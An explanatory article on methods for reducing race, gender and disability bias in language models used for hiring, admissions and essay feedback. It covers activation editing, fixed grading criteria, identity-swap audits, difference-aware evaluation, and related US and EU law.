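Karvonen and Marks directly edited the model's activations, the lists of numbers each layer computes from a text. Activations for prompts about Black and White people differ in a fairly consistent direction. The edit moves every activation along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups and changes nothing else about it.

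Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers, and that they averaged (5, 5) for prompts about White candidates and (2, 1) for matching prompts about Black candidates.

1. Subtract the averages to get (3, 4). This arrow has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the race direction, u = (0.6, 0.8).
2. Find each group's position along u by multiplying matching numbers and adding. The positions are 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 and 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the midpoint is b = 4.5.
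3. Take a new résumé with activation v = (6, 3). Its position is 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6, which is 1.5 past the midpoint.
4. Subtract 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) to get (5.1, 1.8), which sits exactly at the midpoint.

In symbols, the edited activation is v′ = v − (v · u − b)u. If another name on the same résumé had produced the activation (4.2, 0.6), its position would be 3, and the edit would change that activation to (5.1, 1.8) as well. The later layers would then receive the same numbers for both names.

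Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and two names may also differ in directions other than u, so the match is only approximate. The researchers rescaled the numbers before finding the direction and applied the edit at every layer and to every piece of text.

In hiring, gaps that had reached 11 points under anti-bias instructions usually fell below 1 point with the edit and always stayed below 2.5. The edit also reduced the bias from college affiliations, although the researchers had found the direction using simple invented scenarios without résumés. The loss in general ability, measured by a broad multiple-choice exam (MMLU), varied by model.

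| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

Nguyen and Tan used a related edit in their admissions task, with less reliable results. It cut Gemma's bias score from 13.5 to 5.8 on the original prompts. But when they presented the applicants' details as a bulleted list, the same edit reduced the admission rate from 41% to 4%. This may be because they found the race information by a different method and in much smaller models.

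Both studies tested yes-or-no decisions, nearly all about hiring or admissions, and neither tested written feedback. An edit that suppresses race in every sentence might also make a model worse at discussing an essay about segregation, which MMLU scores might not reflect. Only someone with access to a model's internals can make such an edit, so a school using ChatGPT can't.

### Fixed criteria and swapped identities

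A developer can also take the final judgment away from the language model. Isley and colleagues worked with admissions officers to write 396 specific criteria, covering areas such as coursework, work experience and the content of recommendation letters. OpenAI's GPT-5 models rated each application on every criterion, and a simple statistical model fitted to past scores combined the ratings.

To see whether this resists prejudice in past scores, the researchers added some. The real scores ran from 4 to 20. They raised men's scores and lowered women's by an average of b points, for values of b up to 2.5, and trained several systems on the result. One system used embeddings of the full application instead of the criteria. Its bias, meaning the extra points an application gets when its gender cues are changed from female to male, should be about:

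bias = −0.64 + 2 × b × 0.91

Before anyone altered the scores, the system tilted slightly against men (−0.64). Changing the cues moved the estimated probability that the applicant is a man by 0.91. With b at 2.5, the bias was about 3.9 points, and almost no women were in the top fifth of applicants. The criteria-based system had practically no bias at any level of b because its ratings contain little information about gender. Guesses of gender based on those ratings were right only 62% of the time.

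The study simulated the prejudice and used data from one program, so it is more a demonstration than a field test. The weights given to criteria can also be biased. If past graders undervalued public service and women do more of it, the system will learn to undervalue it too. In school grading, a language model would still have to rate the work on each criterion, and the penalties that Jadhav and colleagues found could reappear in those ratings.

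Another method is to score each piece of work twice, once with male cues and once with female cues, and average the results, so swapping the cues cannot change the final score. Isley and colleagues found that their embedding system was biased against men, seemingly because it used gender as a proxy for real strengths that the embeddings had missed. Averaging removed the bias, but the system then admitted fewer women and a weaker class than the criteria did. The method also works only for numerical scores, not written comments.

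To test a chatbot's comments before release, a company can swap the student's identity, compare the replies, and hold the product back if they differ too much. Zhao and colleagues have published the prompts and code for their tutoring test, which a company could adapt. Essay scores also need to be compared by students' first language. Gayed argues that overall accuracy can hide a consistent penalty for some language groups, and that a developer could adjust scores to remove the penalty once someone has shown that it reflects bias and not a real difference in proficiency.

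### When a tool should know about the student

Most of these methods push a model towards treating everyone the same, which is wrong for some students. A student with dyslexia may need short comments, one at a time, and a student new to English may not know what a "counterargument" is. Without this information, a chatbot will give both students the standard reply.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness research has neglected this problem. Of 37 sets of fairness tests they reviewed, 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences. They wrote 16,000 questions, half of which require treating groups differently. One of these asks which headwear a US clothing store with a no-hats rule could refuse at a job interview. The answer is a baseball cap but not a hijab, because employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice. A model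 that always treats groups alike gets every question in that half wrong. The other half tests whether models make distinctions where none belong. Wang and colleagues report that existing methods of reducing bias can make models worse at recognizing legitimate differences.

A model may recognize relevant differences more easily if it works in two steps. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) reports that ten models did significantly better when they first identified those differences and then decided. The test didn't cover teaching, but a teacher could try the same approach by asking the chatbot which facts about a student matter for a revision before asking it for comments.

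Simply restoring the label is a poor solution because it can bring lower expectations along with support. When Tan and colleagues told models that a student had a learning disability, the comments became simpler and more encouraging, but the words "argument," "reasoning" and "analysis" became less common. It should be possible to get the support without the lower expectations by describing the support instead of the diagnosis, for example: "Use short sentences, make one suggestion at a time, and still ask for stronger evidence." This is untested, but it follows the same logic as giving facts about the work.

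When a product is tested, its feedback on the same essay should not change with the student's race. But identical feedback could be a failure if the student has a disability or limited English. A better check in those cases is whether the student gets extra support and as many comments on the argument as anyone else.

### Who can act

Teachers can take four free steps today: leave out names and labels, start a new chat for each student, supply the grading criteria, and check that the comments address the argument. However carefully they read, they can't detect a small bias from the handful of replies they see.

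Vendors can reduce the differences because they control the chatbot's hidden instructions and its connection to school records. They can also test the finished product by running thousands of comparisons that swap the student's race or gender, and they should repeat these tests whenever they change the underlying model.

School districts have leverage before they sign a contract, and could use it to require an audit of the product itself, with a control and several kinds of cue. An audit with about 1,700 comments per label is a modest job for a software company, and several districts could share one set of requirements.

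Schools have some legal reason to check chatbots for bias. In the US, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act prohibits schools that receive federal money from discriminating by race, color or national origin, and Title IX prohibits sex discrimination in education programs that receive it. Other federal laws require schools to support students with disabilities and help English learners overcome language barriers, so a tool that ignores those needs can also cause legal problems. None of these laws prescribes a bias test for chatbots. Isley and colleagues add that an admissions model probably can't legally use gender as an input, and that pushing groups towards equal results might count as illegal "balancing." In the EU, the AI Act classes systems that decide admissions or evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Providers of these systems must examine their data for bias, keep technical documentation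 and allow for human oversight. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, so schools would need to confirm which date applies. EU data protection law separately restricts the use of information about a student's ethnic origin or health.
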